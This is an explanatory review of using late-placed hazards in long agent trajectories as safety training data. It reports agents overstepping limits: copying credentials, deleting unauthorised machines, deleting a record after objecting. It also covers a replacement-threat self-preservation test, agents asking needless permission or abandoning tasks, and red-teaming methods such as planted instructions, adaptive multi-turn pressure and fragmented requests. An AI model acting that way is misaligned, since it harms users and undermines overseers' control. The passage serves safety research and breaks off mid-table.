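# Placing hazards late in long, ordinary agent trajectories as safety training data

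## What is a late hazard in an agent's trajectory?

A late hazard is a point deep in an AI agent's run where an unsafe action becomes possible or someone asks for one. An agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a file system, an email account or a web browser. One run may take dozens of actions, nearly all of them harmless. Developers can build training examples that contain a long stretch of ordinary work, then a hazard, then the response they want from the agent. The idea comes from a suspicion that safety training mostly covers hazards at the very start of a conversation, whereas a working agent may run into one after an hour of routine work.

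### The agent loop

Unlike a chatbot, an agent goes through a loop between reading a message and replying to it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model sends it a prompt, and the model writes either a message to the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model writes a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each new prompt therefore contains the whole of the previous one, with the latest action and its result added at the end.

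A *trajectory* is the full record of a run: the user's messages, the agent's text and tool calls, and the tool results. A *step* is one agent action and its result. Lengths are usually given in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens for one query, counting both input and output. A long run can fill this window. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the history with a much shorter list of items.

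So the trajectory and what the model can see of it may come apart. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, write $c_t$ for the history visible at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action the agent takes there:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the probabilities that the model and its surrounding software assign to each possible action. Whether the agent behaves safely at step 55 depends on $c_{55}$. If the user prohibited something at step 2 and compaction removed that instruction, the agent cannot follow it.

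### Three ways to train on a trajectory

Supervised fine-tuning treats a recorded trajectory as something to imitate. Call everything before a chosen point $x$ and the text that the model ought to produce next $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes each token of the wanted text more probable given what precedes it. *AgentDoG2* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses this loss to train guard models, separate models that judge an agent's actions and do not act themselves. The same formula serves for the acting agent. Length causes a practical difficulty, since some trajectories do not fit in the context window at all. *KLong* (2026) cuts them into overlapping pieces, with the opening material pinned to the front of each and the later history truncated to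 fit. A late step in such a piece comes with a thinner history than the one the agent had when it acted.

Preference training needs two continuations of the same history, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

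where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that copy. Fine-tuning on good examples only ever raises the probability of the good response. A preference pair also pushes down a particular bad one.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own runs instead of a written answer. Each run starts at the beginning of a task or partway through a recorded trajectory, and a scorer gives it a reward. Training then makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. To train its guard models, *AgentDoG2* samples eight responses to each case and compares each response's reward with the group average. This method is also common for training agents.

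Much depends on how the reward weighs safety against finishing the job, which someone has to decide in every such project. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), an earlier project from the same laboratory, trained an acting agent with a utility score $U$ for finishing the job and a safety score $S$. The reward was $U$ on clean tasks, $S$ when the user's request was malicious, and $0.25\,US + 0.25\,S + 0.5\,U$ when the environment contained a planted instruction. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that finishes the job and ignores the planted instruction earns 1. If it finishes the job but also obeys the attacker, it earns 0.5, and if it stays safe by achieving nothing, it earns 0.25.

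### Hazard, prefix, placement, depth

A *hazard* is the point in a trajectory where an unsafe action becomes possible or someone asks for it. It may be a harmful request from the user, a dangerous tool result (such as an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or email), or an unsafe opportunity, where there is no attacker but the agent could finish its task by a forbidden shortcut. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that disables a failing test to make the test suite pass.

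Two benchmarks come up often in this field. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measures whether an agent refuses explicitly harmful multi-step tasks from its user and, if it doesn't refuse, how much of the task it completes. It has 110 base tasks, or 440 with variants. In its standard form it opens with the harmful request, so only the setup comes before the hazard. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures whether an agent with a legitimate task obeys instructions planted in its tool results, and whether it still does the user's task. It has 629 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

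A hazard's *benign prefix* is the ordinary history before it. Its *placement* is the step and message where it appears, and its position within that message. *Hazard depth* is the amount of history before the hazard, which can be measured in completed tasks, steps or tokens.

Suppose an agent is reconciling a company's invoices with its bank payments, and the job takes 60 steps. Each step adds about 1,000 tokens, of which 900 are tool output (an invoice, a page of the ledger) and 100 are the agent's own text, including its tool call. At step 55 something unsafe appears. The user might ask the agent to relabel a payment so that the auditors will miss it. The invoice that the agent opens at that step might contain an instruction to email the ledger to an outside address. Or there might be no attacker, and the agent notices that the totals would agree if it deleted one record it has no permission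 to touch. In each case the benign prefix is 54 steps and about 54,000 tokens long, and the agent wrote only 5,400 of those tokens.

These proportions are realistic, at least for coding. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The median step took in 875 new tokens and produced 214. It also had about 119,000 tokens of earlier history behind it, more than twice the depth of the invoice hazard. (Long sessions supply most of the steps, so this describes a typical step and not a typical session.)

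How deep is the invoice hazard? Counted in completed tasks, its depth is zero, because the user gave the agent one job and the job is not finished. Small changes to the story move the three counts independently:

| Situation when the hazard appears | Completed tasks | Steps | Visible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice run at step 55 | 0 | 54 | 54,000 |
| The same work as nine separate requests of six steps each | 9 | 54 | 54,000 |
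| One huge ledger file, opened in a single step | 0 | 1 | 54,000 |
| The invoice run, compacted to 4,000 tokens after step 50 | 0 | 54 | 8,000 |

Real sessions vary just as widely. In the *TraceLab* data, the median user request led to one further step after the first, the 90th percentile was 20, and the 99th was 86, so a depth of five tasks might mean ten steps or several hundred. About one in ten sessions had at least one compaction, which by Zhu and colleagues' definition removed at least 64,000 tokens at once. The step count keeps rising through a compaction, even though the token count drops sharply.

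Experiments have measured trajectory length in different units. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) counts completed tasks, from 0 to 20, each of which may take several rounds of tool calls. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) counts tokens of padding, up to 200,000, made of random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or unrelated task descriptions. This padding lengthens the context without adding any steps by the agent. Results from the two experiments therefore cannot be plotted on one axis, and an apparent conflict between them may only reflect different meanings of "long".

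"Late" can mean near the end of a run or many steps into it. Step 55 is near the end of a 60-step run and near the beginning of a 600-step run, yet the steps before it could be identical in both. The model's input includes only what has already happened, so its decision can depend on how many steps have passed but not on how many remain, unless something in the history gives that away.

### The argument for late-hazard data

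The case for building such examples has three premises and a conclusion.

Safety examples are mostly short. *AgentDoG2* compares six earlier collections of safety trajectories, which average between 1.5 and 6.9 tool calls and fewer than 5,000 tokens. Those collections test guard models, though, so they are only indirect evidence of what developers train agents on. More directly, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the harmlessness training environments Anthropic used for its Claude 4 models were chats with no tool calls. *AgentDoG 1.5* did fine-tune an acting agent on 28,705 tool-using safety trajectories, but it cut off each example at 16,384 tokens. The invoice run would reach that limit in its seventeenth step, and a cut there would remove the hazard entirely. The claim that safety examples are short is becoming less true as practice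 changes. Anthropic has since added tools to its harmlessness environments, and the new benchmark in *AgentDoG2* averages 49 tool calls and 57,500 tokens, though it too is a test for guard models.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical session had about four user prompts, and each prompt set off about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. In *TraceLab*, the mean session had 101 tool calls and the median only 25. Most sessions therefore end well before step 55, but a minority run far past it and are so long that they account for much of the work agents do. Both datasets are mainly about coding, so we can learn little from them about an agent that handles invoices.

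Behaviour learned on short inputs may not carry over to long ones. The argument depends mostly on this premise. Whether it holds is an empirical question, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training gives too little coverage, a model falls back on habits from pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of general text. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that training on short sequences might explain why one of their models became so much less competent on long inputs.

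Experiments on whether short training data carries over to long agent tasks are less discouraging than these remarks. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models on single-turn conversations, then tested them as email agents with tools and long contexts. In the test, the agent discovers that the company may replace it and has a chance to do harm to prevent that. How well the short data carried over depended on the training that came before it. The two models misbehaved in 68% and 54% of cases before any of this training, and in 48% and 14% after fine-tuning on short conversations with written-out reasoning. When the models were first trained on documents explaining the principles behind the wanted behaviour, fine-tuning on short conversations brought the rates down to 5% and 7%.

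Kutasov and colleagues got an even stronger result from chat data. On a similar set of agent dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 30 million tokens of closely matching dilemmas, filtered so that the assistant always behaved well, only reduced this to 15%. The best set of matching dilemmas, which had 85 million tokens and much better reasoning in the responses, reduced it to about 1%. Three million tokens of chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical problem did equally well. The quality of the responses evidently mattered more than how closely the training data resembled the test.

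Neither study is conclusive about late hazards, because neither varied the length of the history while holding the hazard fixed. An agent's dilemma differs from a chat in its tools, temptations and stakes as well as its length. In Anthropic's tests, adding tool definitions to the chat environments substantially reduced misbehaviour, even when the tools were of no use for the request, so part of the gap between chat and agent is not due to length. Measured refusal rates rise with depth in some experiments and fall in others, so we can't assume that safety decays as a run goes on.

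The conclusion that training sets should include long examples also depends on long examples fixing the problems that short ones leave. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) provides some evidence that they do this for skill. It reports that command-line agents become more reliable with longer training trajectories, with diminishing returns. But an agent can get better at finishing long tasks without getting better at refusing the ones it shouldn't do.

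A fairly simple experiment would test the premise and the assumption together. It would place the same hazards at step 1 in one training set and at step 55 in another, train a copy of the same agent on each set, and test both copies at step 55. If the copies do equally well, the long prefixes had no benefit. A late example from the invoice run is about 55,000 tokens long, while the early version is about 1,000, so it may be fairer to compare one late example with fifty-five different early ones.

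## Do agents refuse less as their histories grow longer?

It depends on what the history contains. Models with no training on late hazards are usually more likely to refuse a harmful request after a run of ordinary completed tasks. Models are less likely to refuse when a user has pressed for the same harmful thing throughout, when the relevant request or rule appeared much earlier, or when they have to infer the harmful goal.

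### Ordinary tasks before a harmful request

The closest to a direct test is Safety Over Depth for Agents (SODA), the benchmark that Sun and colleagues' task counts come from. It has 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account, an email manager and a healthcare portal. The agent first completes some ordinary tasks from the same setting, with real tool calls and results, and then receives the harmful request as its next task. Each request appears at eight depths. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the whole trajectory and decides whether the agent took, or meant to take, a harmful action.

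All seven open-weight models were safer after 20 tasks than after none. The table gives the percentage of requests on which the agent stayed safe.

| Model | 0 tasks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
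| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 67.4 |
| Gemma4-4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 91.8 |

Sun and colleagues call this the *cold-start safety gap*. The two models that started out worst gained the most, and much of the gain came immediately. Llama-3.1-8B gained 33 of its 52 points after a single ordinary task. Between 10 and 20 tasks, six of the seven models gained less than 2.5 points. The result is therefore mainly about the first few tasks, and extrapolating it to a hundred would be hard to justify.

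The gap also appears with requests from outside SODA. When Sun and colleagues put ordinary tasks before AgentHarm requests, average safety rose by 23 points. It rose by 8 points on Agent-SafetyBench, where the harm is often less explicit. Telling the model in its system prompt to refuse harmful requests helped but left most of the gap in place. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-8B was safe 14.8% of the time at depth 0 and 87.4% at depth 20. The gap nearly vanished only in Qwen3.5-9B.

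To find out which part of the history matters, the same team blanked out the user's past requests, the agent's past responses, or both. Averaged over the seven models, the safety rate was 47% with no history. After 20 tasks it was 72% with the full history, 71% with the requests alone, 62% with the responses alone, and 54% with only the empty chat format. Most of the increase came from the past requests, and adding the agent's responses to them raised the rate by only one percentage point.

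Some models depart from these averages. Twenty empty exchanges lowered safety from 44% to 36% in Qwen3-4B and from 60% to 50% in Qwen3-30B, and random text on both sides also lowered it in both models. These results, from Sun and colleagues' own table, are exceptions to their conclusion that any preceding context improves on a cold start. Qwen3.5-9B was safer after random text (77%) than after real work (67%).

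A high safety rate can be misleading, because an agent that has stopped using its tools can do little harm with them. When the researchers replaced each past response with a short agreeable sentence such as "Sure, I can help", Llama-3.1-8B's safety rate reached 90.5%, compared with 57.8% after real work. But the same change cut its accuracy on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, from 79% to 50%. The altered history showed an assistant answering every task in plain text and never calling a tool, and the model continued that pattern.

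The main result holds despite this objection, because the agents chose harmful actions less often while still being able to act. After 20 real tasks, no model lost more than four points on either of the two tool-use tests, and Llama-3.1-8B improved on both.

But measuring accuracy can miss a drop in effort. *No Reset* (2026) compares frontier agents working through a sequence of tasks with the same agents starting each task fresh. The agents wrote 20–60% fewer tokens and took 26–51% fewer turns when they worked in sequence. On one benchmark the drop began at the second task, long before the context window was close to full. An agent that puts in less effort might abandon a harmful task halfway or skip a safety check, so a test of frontier agents late in long histories would need to measure effort as well as harm.

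### Why ordinary tasks might help

Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary tasks gradually activate an "agent persona", which makes the model more cautious. To support this, they recorded the model's hidden state, the vector of internal activity it computes as it reads and writes, at the first token of each response and projected it onto two dimensions. A straight line separated the requests that ended safely from those that ended unsafely with more than 90% accuracy. As the model completed more tasks, its hidden states for the same requests moved across the line to the safe side.

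This shows that the outcome is largely predictable before the agent has written anything, but it is weak evidence about the cause. If the hidden state predicts the outcome and more requests end safely at depth 20, more hidden states must lie on the safe side, whatever the cause. One test of the explanation would be to shift the hidden states at depth 0 in the same direction and see whether the agent starts to refuse. A simple alternative to the persona idea is that a harmful request stands out more after several ordinary ones in the same setting.

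Two other experiments suggest limits to the benefit. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tests six model families on attacks from *AgentDojo*, with ordinary histories of up to 64 tasks. Harmful attempts did not rise systematically with the length of the history. But a long history made each attempt far more dangerous, because the agents had an authorisation mechanism that reused the user's earlier approvals. With no history, none of the harmful actions that a model attempted ran without the user's knowledge, while after 64 tasks at least 98% of them did.

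*The Memory Trap* (2026) contains a more direct counterexample. Agents did routine clean-up chores, during which the user asked them to stop requesting confirmation, and kept notes for later. When the agents had these notes in situations with much higher stakes, their rate of unsafe actions rose from below 1% to between 66% and 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to between 35% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.7. Notes from coding chores raised the rate about as much in everyday-life scenarios as in coding. In a variant where the user had asked the agent to prioritise speed, only 32 of 575 notes tied that preference to the task it was given for.

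Notes differ from a full history, but in one group of scenarios the experimenters also tried the original transcripts, which had about the same effect as the notes. So a history with no attacker and no harmful request can still make an agent less safe. The ordinary tasks in SODA have no safety-related content, whereas the chores in *The Memory Trap* included permission to be less careful. A developer who collects benign prefixes from real sessions will get both kinds of task.

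### Padding instead of tasks

Hadeliya and colleagues found that the effect of padding on refusal varied by model. They used the easiest version of the *AgentHarm* tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that failures would reflect the padding rather than task difficulty. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then more often near the limit of its context window.

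Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell a lot from about 80%, but it is unclear how far. The abstract gives a rate of about 10% at 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes the rate at that length as half the initial one, which would be about 40%.

Neither model's shift in refusals is clear evidence of a change in its willingness to do harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less at 200,000 tokens, but its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it could do almost nothing. Padding made both models safer if safety means that no harm gets done, but if it means that the model refuses, GPT-4.1-nano improved and Grok 4 Fast got worse.

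The main refusal measurements also differ from SODA in where the harmful request appears. The padding came *after* the task description, so the agent read a harmful request, then up to 200,000 tokens of noise, and then had to act. This tests an early hazard followed by a long gap. In SODA, the harmful request is the last thing the agent reads, as it would be for the invoice agent at step 55.

Hadeliya and colleagues also tried placing the padding before the request, which more closely resembles a late hazard. In the two models they compared, scores on harmful tasks then declined more slowly. This fits the idea that an agent handles a nearby request better than a distant one. It also means the agent stays more capable of carrying out a harmful request that comes late.

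The two experiments use different units of length and have no model in common. Unlike the other experiment, SODA uses a history of real work and places the harmful request near the end. Random text also had mixed effects in SODA, with gains in most models and losses in two, so models may simply react unpredictably to a meaningless history.

### When the request or the rule lies far back

If distance is the problem, repeating the request should help. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models that accept images and text. A user asks a harmful question about a picture, such as how to pick the pocket of the person in it. The model either answers directly or first uses tools to zoom in, read text, label objects or run code. Access to tools increased how often models failed to refuse by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

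Takehi and colleagues suspect *context dilution*, in which tool results pile up and bury the original request. They took the requests that a model had refused without tools and grouped them by how many tool calls the model made when it had tools. Failures were close to zero with no calls and rose with one, two, and three or more calls. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the model itself determines how many calls it makes, and a model that is already going to help will probably make more.

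The repetition test avoids that problem. The researchers inserted the original request and image again between the last tool result and the final answer. This left the history unchanged but repeated the request and put it closer to the answer. Failures fell in every model, by 7.6% on average. If the 7.6% is a relative change, it equals about three percentage points, or half of what the tools had added.

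In a control experiment, the team replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture unchanged. Models failed to refuse about as often as with the real tool (34.2% against 34.0%). The effect evidently doesn't require new information from the tools, so something about being in a tool-using loop may itself weaken refusal.

Sometimes a late action is wrong only because it breaks a rule the agent was given early on, such as never to contact outside addresses. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in ordinary, harmless contexts, agents increasingly break prohibitions as their histories grow longer, but continue to meet requirements. They kept starting their messages with a required status line nearly 100% of the time at every depth. The difference between prohibitions and requirements was significant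 in three of the four models with detailed data and absent in Gemma 4 31B. An operator who sees the status line in every message might therefore assume that the agent is still following its other rules even when it isn't.

Compaction adds to the problem. *Governance Decay* (2026) tested agents by stating a policy at the start of a session, filling the context with harmless work until the software compacted it, and then making a request that would violate the policy. Agents mostly stopped following arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on external email, but mostly kept to norms that models tend to uphold without instruction, such as not leaking secret keys.

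For example, the invoice agent can refuse a request at step 55 to hide a payment from the auditors without remembering anything from the first 54 steps. But to avoid deleting a record it isn't allowed to touch, it has to remember its permissions. A long history seems to threaten this second kind of safety much more than the first, so the two would need different training data.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes a way to measure the problem. The agent does the same task twice, once with the safety constraint restated in the current task and once with the constraint only in the earlier history. The test counts cases where the agent finishes safely with the reminder but unsafely without it. Since the agent finishes the task both times, a loss of general ability can't explain the difference.

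### When the agent has to infer the harmful goal

A harmful goal may also be spread over the history in pieces that each look harmless, or at least incomplete. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split 100 harmful requests into two to four fragments each and scattered them through long passages from books. They then asked 15 models to describe the complete procedure. In the control condition, the whole request appeared in one place. The models had no tools and answered a single prompt, so this is only an analogue of an agent's trajectory. The average percentage of safe responses was as follows.

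| Surrounding text | Request stated outright | Request in fragments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 55 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 43 |
| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 42 |

With no surrounding text, having to infer the goal lowered average safety by 45 points. Adding 16,000 tokens of surrounding text lowered it by another 12 points, and the next 48,000 tokens barely changed it. Individual models changed in opposite directions as the text grew longer. GPT-oss-120b fell from about 91% to 40% on the fragmented requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-next were safer at 64,000 tokens than with no surrounding text.

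Lost capability is not a good explanation here. When Fu and colleagues fragmented harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b pieced them together 95–100% of the time at every length. With the hardest kind of fragmentation and 64,000 tokens, it reconstructed every harmless goal but gave a safe response to only 40% of the harmful ones. A model that lost the ability to assemble the pieces as length grew would also have scored as safer, because any response that failed to deliver the harmful content counted as safe.

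A model may be able to do the task and willing to refuse harmful ones, and still fail because it doesn't notice what it has put together, so "lost willingness" isn't quite right either. Fu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. The model assembled the goal without recognising it as harmful in 73% of cases on its lowest reasoning setting and 13% on its highest. In the larger GPT-oss-120b, moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised the share of safe responses from 12% to 63% at 64,000 tokens, and from 72% to 92% with no surrounding text. More reasoning helps most when the context is long, though many failures remain.

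### When the user keeps pushing

Results look much worse when the history is adversarial. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user tried to talk agents into breaking a policy, changing its approach after each response. The benchmark combines 22 types of attack with 35 scenarios, and an average run has 14.7 turns. For four of the 13 models, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent did something prohibited when the user had one, four or eight turns, or the full run.

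| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

These numbers are cumulative, so they can't be compared directly with those from SODA. Let $h_t$ be the chance that an agent fails at turn $t$, given that it hasn't failed before. The chance of at least one failure within $T$ turns is

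$$F(T) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

This can only stay level or rise as $T$ grows, even if the agent becomes safer with every turn. The table suggests that GPT-4o may have done so. It failed in 5% of runs on the first turn. If we treat the four columns as points on one curve, its cumulative failure rate then rose by about 2 points per turn over the next three turns, 1.5 over the four after that, and less than 1 from then on. The easiest targets fail first and drop out, so this doesn't prove that a given agent becomes more careful. Repeating a test can also raise the cumulative failure rate without making any single history longer. When Asif and colleagues ran the same tests five times from scratch, GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 23% on one attempt to 42% over five.

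Asif and colleagues also plot when failures happen. None occurred in the first four turns, half had occurred by turn 11, and the last came at turn 19. The plot covers only 16 unsafe trajectories, and they can't be typical, since 11 of the 13 models sometimes failed on the first turn in the other test. Many of the attacks also begin with legitimate requests, so some failures may come late only because the harmful request did.

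The most informative comparison in *BLINDSPOT* is between a user who sees the agent's responses and adapts to them and one who pursues the same aim without seeing them. Adaptation raised the failure rate in every model, by a factor of 1.6 to 4. The rate rose from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. The content of the user's turns therefore matters a great deal, apart from how many there are.

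*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured the share of safe responses at each point in a conversation, which avoids the problem with cumulative numbers. The study tested three open-weight chat models, without tools, on two harmful prompts, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up. The share of safe responses was 85–100% at the first response, 38–61% at the sixth, and 15–44% at the fifty-first.

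One of the three was Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which went from 83% safe to 92% after 20 ordinary tasks in SODA. Under pressure from a persistent user, it was safe in only 38% of sixth responses on one prompt and 52% on the other. The two experiments differ in their requests, judges and presence of tools, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the same model moved so far in opposite directions that length seems unlikely to be the cause.

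Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length itself makes the responses worse. As their conversations go on, the history fills up with harmful requests and the model's own concessions, and either could make the next concession more likely. The simulated user's messages became milder, according to the safety classifier, while the assistant's responses continued to get worse, so the latest message alone doesn't account for the decline. But a mild message can still serve a harmful purpose, as "please continue" does when it follows a harmful request.

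Benign and adversarial prefixes of the same length therefore train different skills. An agent that has learned to refuse after 54 steps of bookkeeping may have learned nothing about resisting a user who makes the same request 54 times.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Agents sometimes refuse a task in writing and then act anyway, which the discussion above does not account for. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four of them (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) objected in writing and then used their tools anyway. In the run that the paper describes in detail, the agent called the deletion unethical and illegal, read the database file several times, and then wrote code to remove the record. Mistral-7B voiced no objection but took no unsafe action.

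The study is very small, with one malicious task, one run per model and at most ten turns. Its scoring is strict, since any tool call counted as a failure, even one that only read a file. The setup also made failures more likely, because the agent wrote a short plan and then entered its tool loop whatever the plan said. In a system like Codex, a refusal written to the user would normally have stopped the work.

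Hadeliya and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their padded tasks. A small share of refusals came after the agent had made at least one tool call, and this share grew with padding, especially in Grok 4 Fast. Such a run counts as a refusal even if the agent has already looked up the victim's address. SODA's judge checks the whole trajectory for harmful actions, which shows what the agent did better than a search for refusal language does. Training examples have a similar problem if they stop as soon as the agent has written its refusal, because they don't show the agent what it should do on the next step.

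## How do harmful requests, dangerous tool results and unsafe opportunities differ?

They differ in who is responsible for the harm, where the evidence of it appears, and what the agent should do. The agent should refuse a harmful request from its user. If an attacker has planted an instruction in a tool result, the agent should ignore it and finish the user's task. If the agent comes across a forbidden shortcut with no attacker involved, it should find a permitted route, ask, or stop. Training the agent to refuse in all three cases would teach it the wrong response to the last two.

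### Three versions of step 55

Suppose the invoice agent has completed 54 harmless steps, and at step 55 the company's payroll data is at risk. The user might ask the agent to email the payroll file to a private address. An invoice the agent opens might contain the same instruction. Or the agent might try to open the payroll file to explain a discrepancy, get an access error, and find a colleague's password in a shared folder.

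| | User's request | Instruction in an invoice | Colleague's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | The user | Whoever planted the instruction | No attacker; the agent's own choice would cause the harm |
| Visible evidence | The request, plus anything in the history about the user's authority | A command in a document that should contain only data | The access error, and the fact that the password belongs to someone else |
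| Right response | Refuse to send the file | Ignore the instruction | Leave the password alone, then find a permitted route, ask for access, or stop |
| The invoice job | Continue if the user still wants it | Finish it | Finish whatever doesn't need the file and report the gap |

The first two versions could contain an identical harmful tool call, with the same attachment and address. Even the sentence that prompts the call could be the same, differing only in whether it appears in the user's message or in a tool result.

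An agent can handle the invoice correctly without recognising any harm, because text in an invoice has no authority to give it orders. Obeying a planted instruction to finish with the word "HACKED!" does no damage, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) counts it as a failure. The user does have authority over the agent, so the agent has to judge whether the user's request is acceptable, which may depend on whether the user is allowed to release payroll data.

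In the password version, nobody has proposed anything wrong, so the harm would first appear in the agent's plan. A filter that scanned every earlier message for harmful content would find only an ordinary task, an ordinary error and a carelessly stored password.

(The three also call for different edits when a developer builds them into a recorded run: a new user message, an altered tool result, or a change to what the environment permits.)

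### Why a refusal is often the wrong target

OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding agent, on each kind of hazard separately. To teach refusal, it generated prompts, code and environment settings involving malware, including ambiguous cases where the model should still give some help. It also trained the model to ignore planted instructions while coding, and rewarded it for leaving users' edits alone. The model refused every malware request in one test set and ignored every planted instruction in another. It scored only 0.75 out of 1 on avoiding destructive actions, which tests how it handles unsafe opportunities.

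Some of the planted instructions in OpenAI's test are meant to make the model abandon its current task. An agent that refuses to continue whenever it sees a suspicious document does what this attacker wants. Anyone who can send the company an invoice could then halt its accounting. The reward in *AgentDoG 1.5*, described earlier, discourages this by giving only a quarter of the full score to an agent that stays safe by achieving nothing.

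OpenAI trained later models against an automated attacker that searches for instructions that work when planted in outside content. The training was also meant to preserve the models' ability to finish legitimate tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

In the password example, the agent has nothing obvious to refuse. The user's request for a reconciliation is legitimate, so refusing the job would be wrong. Training examples that pair access errors with refusals might also teach the agent to give up whenever it gets an access error, even though these errors are common in ordinary work and most have a permitted solution.

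The right response to an unsafe opportunity depends on whether a permitted route exists and whether the user has already settled the question, so agents shouldn't be trained to always ask the user either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test for agents that ask permission when the task is already clear and no policy requires it, and classifies this as a way of avoiding work.

Even when a request is harmful, the agent should refuse only that request. The invoice agent should decline to send the payroll file, but it has no reason to abandon the other invoices. A training example that ends with the refusal doesn't show the agent continuing with those invoices.

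### Risks with no attacker

The password version closely resembles an incident inside OpenAI. A user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, to keep a pipeline running, but a job on a remote machine could not read its cloud files. The model searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied access tokens to the remote one and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to find or move credentials.

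In another case, the user authorised the model to delete three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed their active processes and force-removed working directories. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to a habit of treating actions as allowed unless clearly prohibited. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue real internal coding sessions from the same points. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, although the absolute rate was low. Prompts that stressed persistence could make the problem worse.

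*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built entirely from risks of this kind. In its 596 trajectories, the user is benign, the tools work as described and no tool result contains an attack. The paper sorts what can go wrong into five kinds of constraint violation. The table applies the paper's questions to the invoice agent.

| Constraint | Question | A violation in the invoice run |
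|---|---|---|
| Goal | Did the user authorise this? | The user asks for a list of overdue invoices, and the agent pays them |
| Capability | Can the system support it? | The account can only read the ledger, and the agent tries to edit it |
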